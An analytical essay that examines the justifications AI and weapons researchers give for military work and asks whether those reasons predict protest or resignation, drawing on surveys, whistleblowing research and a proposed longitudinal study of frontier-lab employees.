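The most common argument for military AI is that a country has to defend itself. Alexander Karp, Palantir's chief executive, wrote in 2020 that a country that asks people to risk their lives has a duty to give them what they need. Defence is a strong reason to build systems that shoot down incoming missiles, but a weaker reason to accept a contract that allows AI to be used for every lawful purpose, because that includes purposes unrelated to defence.

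A second justification appeals to democratic authority. Elected governments decide when to go to war, and a software company that can veto a military operation has taken some of that power from them. The argument is strongest if the company's owner supports the other side in the war. Teller made a similar argument in 1945.

A democracy has the right to decide what its army does, but that doesn't oblige any particular engineer to help. Voters also can't judge secret uses, and the law may lag behind the technology. Legal experts told Nolan that US agencies may lawfully buy people's data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which amounts to mass surveillance. American voters may not want companies to defer completely to the government. In a February 2026 poll of 1,976 adults, most said tech companies should be allowed to set limits on AI, and 79% wanted a human to make the final decision before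 any use of lethal force (ITIF, *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits*, 2026).

Supporters of military AI also say that better targeting saves civilians. A system that can tell an ambulance from an armoured car may prevent an attack on the ambulance. Liguori objects that the technology makes it easier to escalate "the brutality of war". Both can be true. If AI halves the number of civilians killed in each strike but makes strikes so quick and cheap that the army carries out three times as many, civilian deaths rise by 50%. So whether better targeting saves civilians depends on how commanders use the system, which an engineer without access to classified records can't check.

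### AI researchers in China

China has had no public petition like the one against Maven and no well-known resignation over military AI. Americans who make the race argument may take this to mean that Chinese researchers don't object.

Chinese scientists have spoken publicly about the dangers of AI. In March 2024 Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, two of the country's most prominent computer scientists, joined Bengio and others in a statement from Beijing that proposed international red lines. One was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. But the signers asked for rules that would bind every country, and the Chinese government also says it wants AI to be safe, so signing was far less risky than criticizing the Chinese army's use of AI would be.

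Chinese programmers have also protested against their employers. In 2019 they used the American code-sharing site GitHub to list companies that made people work from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week. Many took part under pseudonyms, and several Chinese web browsers blocked the page. The campaign was about working hours, so it is weak evidence of what programmers think about weapons, but it shows that some will object when they can hide their names.

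A researcher in China who objected publicly would have little protection. The country doesn't allow independent unions, and a 2017 law requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. That instruction would make it harder for them to leave and speak from abroad.

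Suppose that 1,000 researchers do military work and that each objector has a one-in-1,000 chance of speaking publicly. If a third of them object, there is a 72% chance that nobody speaks. If only 5% object, the chance is 95%. Silence is only about 1.3 times as likely in the second case, so it should hardly change anyone's estimate of how many object. It also gives no reason to assume that most researchers privately object. Many Chinese researchers may sincerely believe that their country needs military AI for its defence, as many American researchers do.

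Silence is hard to interpret even where speaking is fairly safe. In February 2026, Turner asked Bengio to support Anthropic publicly, and Bengio's office declined without saying why. Bengio had earlier said he was "very firmly against" military uses of AI, so it would be wrong to read his silence as approval.

### How companies and state programmes differ

In state-directed programmes, the government sets the goals, secrecy rules and staffing. The nuclear and biological weapons scientists worked in such programmes, and their experiences differed from those of AI company staff in several ways.

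| | AI companies | State-directed programmes | Evidence for a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language of duty | Staff mostly cite benefits, safety and worse rivals | Scientists often cited defence of the country or prevention of war | Fair, with much overlap |
| Secrecy | Staff know the model but may not know how customers use it | Officials restricted what scientists could know and discuss | Strong |
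| Pay | Salaries are high, and shares can make staff rich | Scientists got secure salaries, good equipment and sometimes privileges | Strong on amounts, weak on effects |
| Freedom to leave | Staff can resign when they like | Some scientists needed permission | Strong for wartime and the Soviet Union |
| Legal penalty | Dismissal, lawsuits and sometimes lost shares | Prosecution for revealing secrets, and possibly death in the Soviet Union | Strong |
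| Rival employers | Several companies, evaluators and nonprofits compete for staff | Few other employers, if any, did the same work | Strong |
| Access to the press | People who leave can publish within days | Some waited decades | Strong |

War and dictatorship explain some of these differences better than state control does. Rotblat needed permission to leave Los Alamos during the war, and Kapitsa needed Stalin's permission to leave the Soviet bomb project. But a weapons designer at Livermore in the 1980s could resign much as a Google engineer can, as long as he kept the secrets he had learned. It would be fairer to compare AI companies with government laboratories in democracies at peace. The clearest remaining differences are the laboratories' secrecy, the legal penalties for breaking it, and the shortage of rival employers.

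Access to the press probably has more effect on whether historians learn of dissent than on whether scientists feel it. If other people left Los Alamos as quietly as Rotblat did, there might be no record of it. So the larger number of known protests at AI companies doesn't show that their staff are more troubled by their work than the Los Alamos scientists were.

Nobody has measured whether owning shares does more to keep AI researchers in their jobs or to help them afford to leave, so the effect of pay is mostly a guess. State scientists also had material reasons to stay, as Gusterson found at Livermore.

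The idea that the language of duty discourages dissent is also a guess. Sakharov called himself a soldier and stayed in weapons work for 20 years, but he also appealed to Khrushchev, perhaps partly because he felt responsible for the weapons. A sense of duty can lead people to obey orders or to object to them, depending on what they think their duty is.

Classified contracts are making the two settings more alike. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan feared that the military would use improvements to Gemini to harm people, without enough oversight. Engineers without a security clearance may never find out whether this happens, and those with a clearance who do find out could go to prison for telling a journalist.

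## Whether justifications predict dissent

Most of the physicists who joined the Manhattan Project for fear of a German bomb kept working after Germany was out of the race, and most Google employees stayed after the company dropped its ban on weapons work. A few people in each place left. Perhaps an observer could have picked them out beforehand from the reasons they gave for being there. There are three main hypotheses:

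1. Justifications predict who dissents. Among people in similar jobs, those who give one reason object or leave more often than those who give another.
2. Justifications predict only when people dissent and what form it takes. Someone who works to beat a rival is no more likely to object than a colleague who works to cure diseases, but if she does, it will be after the rival drops out.
3. Circumstances predict dissent, and the justifications follow. People object or leave when they can afford to and have somewhere to go, and then give reasons that fit what they did.

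More than one of these could be partly true. To tell them apart, somebody would have to record people's reasons before anyone dissented, and then see who did. Nobody seems to have done this at an AI company, so most of the evidence comes from research on related questions, such as whether people do what they say they would.

### What people say they would do

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. In the autumn of 2019, 58% of them strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons. Zhang and colleagues asked everyone who opposed such work, strongly or somewhat, what they would do if their own organization took it on. Of these opponents, three-quarters said they would avoid the project, 42% (31% of all respondents) said they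 would resign or threaten to, and fewer than 1% said they would do nothing.

Google employees had faced a similar choice the year before over Project Maven. Nearly 4,000 signed the petition and about a dozen resigned, or 0.3% of the number who signed. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because Maven analysed drone footage and didn't choose targets by itself. The survey also counted threats to resign. Google gave in within months, so anyone who had threatened to resign didn't have to.

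Google's 2026 Pentagon contract is a better test, since its limit on autonomous weapons may not bind the Pentagon. If 31% of Google DeepMind's roughly 1,000 British staff had resigned or threatened to, that would be about 310 people. Press reports name only a few people who left over the contract and mention several others. Threats made in private don't appear in public records, so the real number who resigned or threatened to could be much higher. Some staff may also have thought that signing the contract was not the same as deciding to build autonomous weapons.

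The survey probably overstates what people at companies would do. Only 17% of the researchers Zhang and colleagues contacted took part, and respondents were more likely than non-respondents to be academics. A professor risks little by saying she would resign if her university built autonomous weapons, because it almost certainly won't build them.

An experiment in Amsterdam found an even larger gap between words and conduct. Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange (2012), in *To defy or not to defy*, had a stern experimenter tell 149 students about a study of sensory deprivation that had left people in Rome panicking and hallucinating. He said he wanted to repeat it on students, and asked each participant to write an enthusiastic message urging friends to take part, without mentioning the bad effects. He then left the room. Participants could report him anonymously to a research committee using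 forms nearby.

A separate group of 138 students read a description of this set-up and said what they would do.

| | Said they would | Did |
|---|---|---|
| Write the message | 3.6% | 76.5% |
| Refuse | 31.9% | 14.1% |
| Report the experimenter | 64.5% | 9.4% |

Nine of the 14 students who reported him had written the message first, so an observer who saw only the messages would have counted them as obedient. A manager might make the same mistake about an employee who does what she is told and then tips off a regulator.

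Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange also measured six personality traits and how much each student cared about other people's gains. None of these differed significantly between those who obeyed, refused or reported, but only 35 people refused or reported, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference. The set-up seems to matter a good deal. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Defying unjust authority* (2010), Bocchiaro and Zimbardo told participants to make increasingly hostile comments to another person whenever he made a mistake, and only 30% obeyed throughout. Perhaps it is harder to insult a stranger directly than to mislead a friend in writing.

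These results fit the hypothesis that circumstances predict dissent, but they don't rule out the others. If 42% of researchers say they would resign and only 1% do, the survey greatly overestimates how many will resign, but it could still be a good guide to who will, if everyone who resigns comes from the 42%. Testing this would require surveying people and then tracking what those same people do, which neither the survey nor the Amsterdam experiment did.

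### Who blows the whistle

Research on whistleblowing comes closer to this. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) combined 26 samples totaling 18,781 people. People's characteristics, their workplaces and the kind of wrongdoing were all more strongly related to whether people said they would report wrongdoing than to whether they did. Only two of the studies measured both, and in those the correlation between intending to report and actually reporting averaged 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

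That figure may understate how well intentions predict whistleblowing, as Bjørkelo and Bye explain in *On the Appropriatness of Research Design*. One of the two studies asked fast-food workers whether they would report a colleague who stole French fries, and also whether they had reported one in the past year, so it measured their intentions after any reporting had happened. A worker who had reported a thief and suffered for it might say she wouldn't do it again, which would hide any link between her earlier intention and her report. In 2012, Bjørkelo and Bye knew of no published field study that had measured possible causes first and whistleblowing later.

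Timing also makes other results hard to interpret. Job satisfaction had almost no relationship with people's willingness to report wrongdoing, but people who had actually reported it were slightly more satisfied than those who had kept quiet. Satisfied employees may be more willing to take the risk when they have something to report, or dissatisfied whistleblowers may have left before they could be surveyed. A survey of current staff at an AI company would have the same problem.

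*Intention without action?* (Oelrich, 2021) used a single questionnaire to compare real and imagined decisions about reporting serious economic crime at work among 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia. Employees who had suspected such a crime said whether they had reported it, and the rest said whether they would. Mostly the same factors mattered in both groups, but fear of retaliation appeared to weigh about four times as heavily in real decisions as in imagined ones.

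The two groups answered on different scales, which weakens this evidence that people underestimate the effect of their circumstances. People with real cases could only answer yes or no, which Oelrich scored as 5 or 1, while people with imagined cases could choose any number from 1 to 5. Forcing answers to the extremes can make an effect look larger. When the comparison included only the imagined cases with answers of 1 or 5, the difference in the effect of fear almost disappeared.

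The best evidence that moral outlook predicts who reports wrongdoing comes from a 2010 survey of 42,020 US federal employees. *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019) compared two groups who had seen wrongdoing in the past year: 1,764 people who reported it to someone with authority and 1,312 who reported it to nobody. Concern for people outside one's own group was the strongest of 14 predictors. One extra point on its five-point scale multiplied the odds of reporting by about 1.3, which would raise an average employee's chance from 57% to about 64%.

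Survey respondents also rated how much worries about harming the organization or upsetting colleagues would affect a decision to report. Such worries are close to a justification when an employee gives them as her reason for keeping quiet. But they were weak predictors, since one extra point on the four-point scale would lower the chance of reporting from 57% to about 54%.

The same data are evidence against the idea that justifications predict the form of dissent. Moral concerns did not significantly predict whether someone took a complaint outside the organization. People were more likely to complain internally if they thought their employer was fair, or if they had received some education about how to report wrongdoing. If AI companies are similar, whether a researcher goes to a manager or a journalist may depend more on her employer than on her reason for building AI.

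However, the federal employees described their values after deciding whether to report, and may have adjusted the values to fit their decision. Dungan and colleagues therefore ran a second study, in which 150 workers described their values before learning that the study was about whistleblowing. The same two concerns predicted what these workers said they would do in an imaginary case. Neither study measured people's values first and then their conduct.

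The evidence that circumstances predict dissent has a similar problem. According to The Psychologist, a 2012 study by Miceli, Near and two colleagues suggests that employers should teach staff what counts as sufficient evidence, discourage them from dismissing each other's concerns and make them feel they have more leverage. Bjørkelo and Bye report that perceived leverage predicted reporting better than a proactive personality. That supports the view that circumstances matter most, but someone whose complaint succeeded would naturally remember having had leverage.

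### Moral disengagement scales

Psychologists have developed questionnaires based on Bandura's account of moral disengagement, or how people silence their consciences. *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches*, a systematic review of whistleblowing intentions, says that morally disengaged people are less inclined to report wrongdoing, but cites only one study for this. It also links better moral reasoning to greater willingness to report. A field experiment that Dungan and colleagues describe found the opposite for actual reports, which is another reason not to treat intentions as a substitute for conduct.

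There is more research on whether morally disengaged people behave badly. *Exploring the antecedents of unethical pro-organizational behavior (UPB)* (2023) combined 67 studies covering 20,957 people and found a link between moral disengagement and unethical acts meant to help an employer. This is more relevant to AI companies than research on stealing from an employer would be. Still, most people who train frontier models don't think they are doing anything unethical, and someone can refuse to falsify a safety report without objecting to the model it describes.

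The questionnaires also measure something broader than a person's reason for doing a job. The statements used in *How Ethical Leadership Prompts Employees' Voice Behavior?* include claims that people aren't to blame for questionable things an authority told them to do and that petty shoplifting is hardly worth worrying about. A researcher could reject both and still believe that someone else would build superintelligence if she resigned. The study's measure of speaking up included suggesting useful new projects, so an engineer could score highly by proposing a faster way to train models.

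Scores on these scales might predict which employees would help hide a failed safety test. They don't show whether people who make the race argument dissent more than people who cite AI's benefits, because nobody appears to have questioned both groups and then tracked what they did.

### How little a common reason can predict

Even if justifications do predict who dissents, they may be nearly useless for identifying individual dissenters, because public departures are so rare. Suppose that 20 of a company's 5,000 staff leave publicly in protest, and that 80% of them and 60% of everyone else had earlier given the same reason for working there. Only 16 of the 3,004 people who gave that reason, or about 0.5%, would be among those who left.

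| | Gave the reason | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left publicly | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Everyone else | 2,988 | 1,992 | 4,980 |
| Chance of leaving publicly | 0.53% | 0.20% | 0.40% |

An employee who gives this reason has about a 0.53% chance of leaving publicly in protest, compared with 0.40% for all employees. People who give it are nearly three times as likely to leave in protest as people who don't, but 2,988 of the 3,004 who give it don't do so. For the reason to imply even odds of leaving in protest, only 16 of the 4,980 employees who don't leave in protest could hold it, instead of 2,988.

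A reason can influence people even if it predicts poorly what each person will do. Smoking causes lung cancer, though most smokers never get it. But the numbers here are too small to be sure that the difference is real. If leavers were no more likely than anyone else to hold the reason, at least 16 of the 20 would still hold it about 5% of the time. Someone who tested ten unrelated reasons would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one with a result this strong by luck.

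Reasons could be more useful for predicting kinds of dissent that happen more often. If 500 of the 5,000 employees objected to a manager, and the other percentages stayed the same, 13% of those who gave the reason would object, compared with 5% of those who didn't. That difference could help a company predict where its next internal complaint would come from.

Anyone studying this would also have to decide which reason to assign to each AI researcher. NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* lists three common ones: the benefits outweigh the risk, nobody can learn to make AI safe without building it, and a worse company would otherwise build it first. Many AI researchers would agree with all three.

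Believing that AI is dangerous doesn't separate the groups either. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* quotes Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI researcher who called the current pace "frankly terrifying" but was still at the company. It also quotes Jonathan Richard Schwarz, who had left Google DeepMind after seven years and turned down offers from other AI companies. After Coxon resigned, one of his colleagues at Anthropic wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying", according to The Irish Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

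### Which came first

Most of what the public knows about researchers' reasons comes from people who left and explained themselves. Studying only cases that ended in dissent, which is called selection on the outcome, can show what dissenters have in common but not whether other people share it. If 80% of those who left mention lost trust in their managers, we learn very little about whether lost trust predicts leaving until we know how many of those who stayed have lost it too.

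*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that whistleblowers often had to overcome a fear of retaliation, and that 57–67% of them suffered it. But everyone in the sample spoke up, so the study can't show how many others felt the same fear and kept quiet. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a study of AI workers who kept quiet about safety concerns for fear of damaging their reputations. A researcher comparing people who dissented with people who stayed silent would misunderstand the silent group if she counted these workers as content.

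A reason can also seem to cause dissent when it is merely common in a job whose holders dissent more often. Suppose a company has 500 safety researchers and 4,500 other staff. Nine in ten of the safety researchers say they are there to do good from inside, as do two in ten of the others. Whatever reason they give, 2% of the safety researchers leave publicly, because outside evaluators want to hire them, and 0.2% of the others do. Across the company, people who say they are there to do good from inside will be more than three times as likely to leave publicly as people who don't. To avoid this mistake, a study would have to compare safety researchers with other safety researchers.

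The reasons people give after they act are weak evidence of why they acted, even if they are honest. In the Amsterdam experiment, students who had obeyed said that the experimenter had asked them to or that it was expected, while those who had refused said they would have felt responsible for the harm. A sense of responsibility may have made them refuse, but both groups also had good reason to see their own responsibility in whatever way justified what they had just done. Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange warn that explanations people give long after an act of defiance can be of little value, and the same caution applies to answers given half an hour later.

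What happens after someone speaks up can also change her account of it. *What Happens After Whistleblowing?* (Edirisinghe, Vleugels and colleagues, 2025) reports that research often links this period with significant harm to the whistleblower. Someone who has lost her career over a decision has good reason to remember it as a matter of conscience, while her former employer has a motive to remember her as difficult.

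Under reverse causation, staying or leaving produces the justification. An engineer might take the job for the pay, stay for five years, and come to believe that a replacement would be worse. Someone who later surveyed engineers like her would find that those who believe this tend to stay, and might conclude that the belief keeps them there. Something similar seems to happen with misconduct. *Withstanding moral disengagement* (2023) examines how earlier misconduct at work can lead to more of it through moral disengagement. This did not happen among employees confident that they could regulate their own moral conduct.

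### Applying the failed-condition test

The failed-condition test avoids some of these problems, but it requires a record of the person's reason from before anyone knew the outcome. In most known cases, no such record is public.

| Who | Fact the reason depended on | When the reason became public | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph Rotblat | Germany might build a bomb | About 40 years after he left | He left Los Alamos |
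| Signers of the final Chicago petition | Germany might attack with a bomb | After Germany's defeat | They asked for limits on the bomb's use, but didn't ask to stop building it |
| Ken Alibek | The United States had a secret biological weapons programme | In his 1999 memoir | He resigned soon after visiting American sites |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI would become more responsible as AGI approached | After he left | He resigned |
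| Jacob Coxon | Governments would coordinate a slowdown if necessary | After he left | He resigned |
| Anthropic | Its safeguards would keep up with its models | In its 2023 policy | It strengthened its safeguards, then dropped the pledge |

Only Anthropic's condition was public beforehand, and Anthropic is a company. The individuals may all have remembered accurately, but a reader who didn't know them can't check.

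The table also leaves out nearly everyone who had the same reason and stayed. Many of Rotblat's colleagues shared his fear of a German bomb, so that fear by itself could not have predicted which of them would leave. If some of them felt it more strongly than others, that difference could have helped predict who left, but nobody measured it in 1943.

The cases better support the idea that justifications predict when people dissent. Alibek and Rotblat both left soon after learning that their conditions had failed, though other events may have hastened both departures. Sofia Liguori's case at Google DeepMind is clearer evidence, because she stopped working the day after the company announced its Pentagon contract. But she didn't resign until months later, so her circumstances may have influenced when she resigned.

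The Chicago signers show that a justification may not predict the form dissent takes. Someone who knew only that they had feared a German attack would have expected them to ask for work on the bomb to stop when Germany surrendered. Instead they tried to influence how the government used it, which was the decision still open. The "Pacing the Frontier" petition matches its signers' concerns more closely, since people worried about competition between companies appealed to a government. But two of those companies had endorsed the appeal, so it was also the safest thing to sign.

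A few people have stated conditions in advance that outsiders can check, as Joe Carlsmith did about his public writing. If Anthropic ever stops him from writing what he wants, anyone can compare his response with what he said beforehand.

### A study that would settle more

A better study would begin with people who are still at the companies. Suppose an independent institute recruited 2,000 employees from several frontier AI companies and asked each of them to record:

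1. Their reasons for doing the work, in order of importance.
2. What would make them stop, in terms that somebody else could check.
3. What they would do then, such as object to a manager, refuse a task, resign quietly or resign in public.
4. Their circumstances, including their job, savings, visa, unvested shares, outside offers and friends who had left.

The institute would repeat the questions every six months for three years, including to people who had moved elsewhere. It would count private objections and refusals as well as public protests, because even if the rate in the earlier example were annual, a group of 2,000 people would produce only about eight public departures a year. A separate panel would decide whether each person's condition had been met, without knowing what the person had done.

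If justifications predict who dissents, the reasons people gave at the start, combined with their circumstances, should predict dissent better than their circumstances alone. If justifications predict when people dissent, dissent should rise soon after a person's stated condition for dissenting is met, but not among colleagues in similar jobs whose conditions haven't been met. If circumstances drive people's decisions and the justifications follow, vesting dates for shares should predict departures better than broken promises do, and people's stated reasons should change after they decide to stay or go.

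Company-wide events would be especially informative. When a company drops a safety pledge, everyone hears the news at about the same time, but only some employees will have written that they were relying on it. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 had written this, and 15% of them objected or left in the next six months, compared with 8% of the rest. A difference that large would very rarely arise by chance. It could still reflect some other difference between the groups, so the institute would also need to know about their jobs and savings.

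Writing down a condition might make people more likely to act on it. The institute could test this by asking a random half of the participants to state conditions and the other half only to list their reasons. If the first half dissented more, employees could also use the exercise outside the study. Some participants would be unable to name any condition, and the study could check whether they stayed longer than the others.

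The hardest part would be persuading people to take part. An employee would have to trust that her manager would never see a list of things that might make her resign, and the people most afraid of this would be the most likely to decline. Bjørkelo and Bye describe a comparable survey that worked in Norway. It asked people about whistleblowing and workplace bullying three times. The national statistics office matched each person's answers over time and gave the researchers only anonymous data. In the first round, 56% responded.

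A smaller study could start sooner. Some of the 524 researchers who answered the 2019 survey have probably worked for companies that later accepted military contracts. Zhang and colleagues promised respondents privacy and have not released individual answers, so only they could ask those researchers, with their consent, what they did when their employer signed a military contract.
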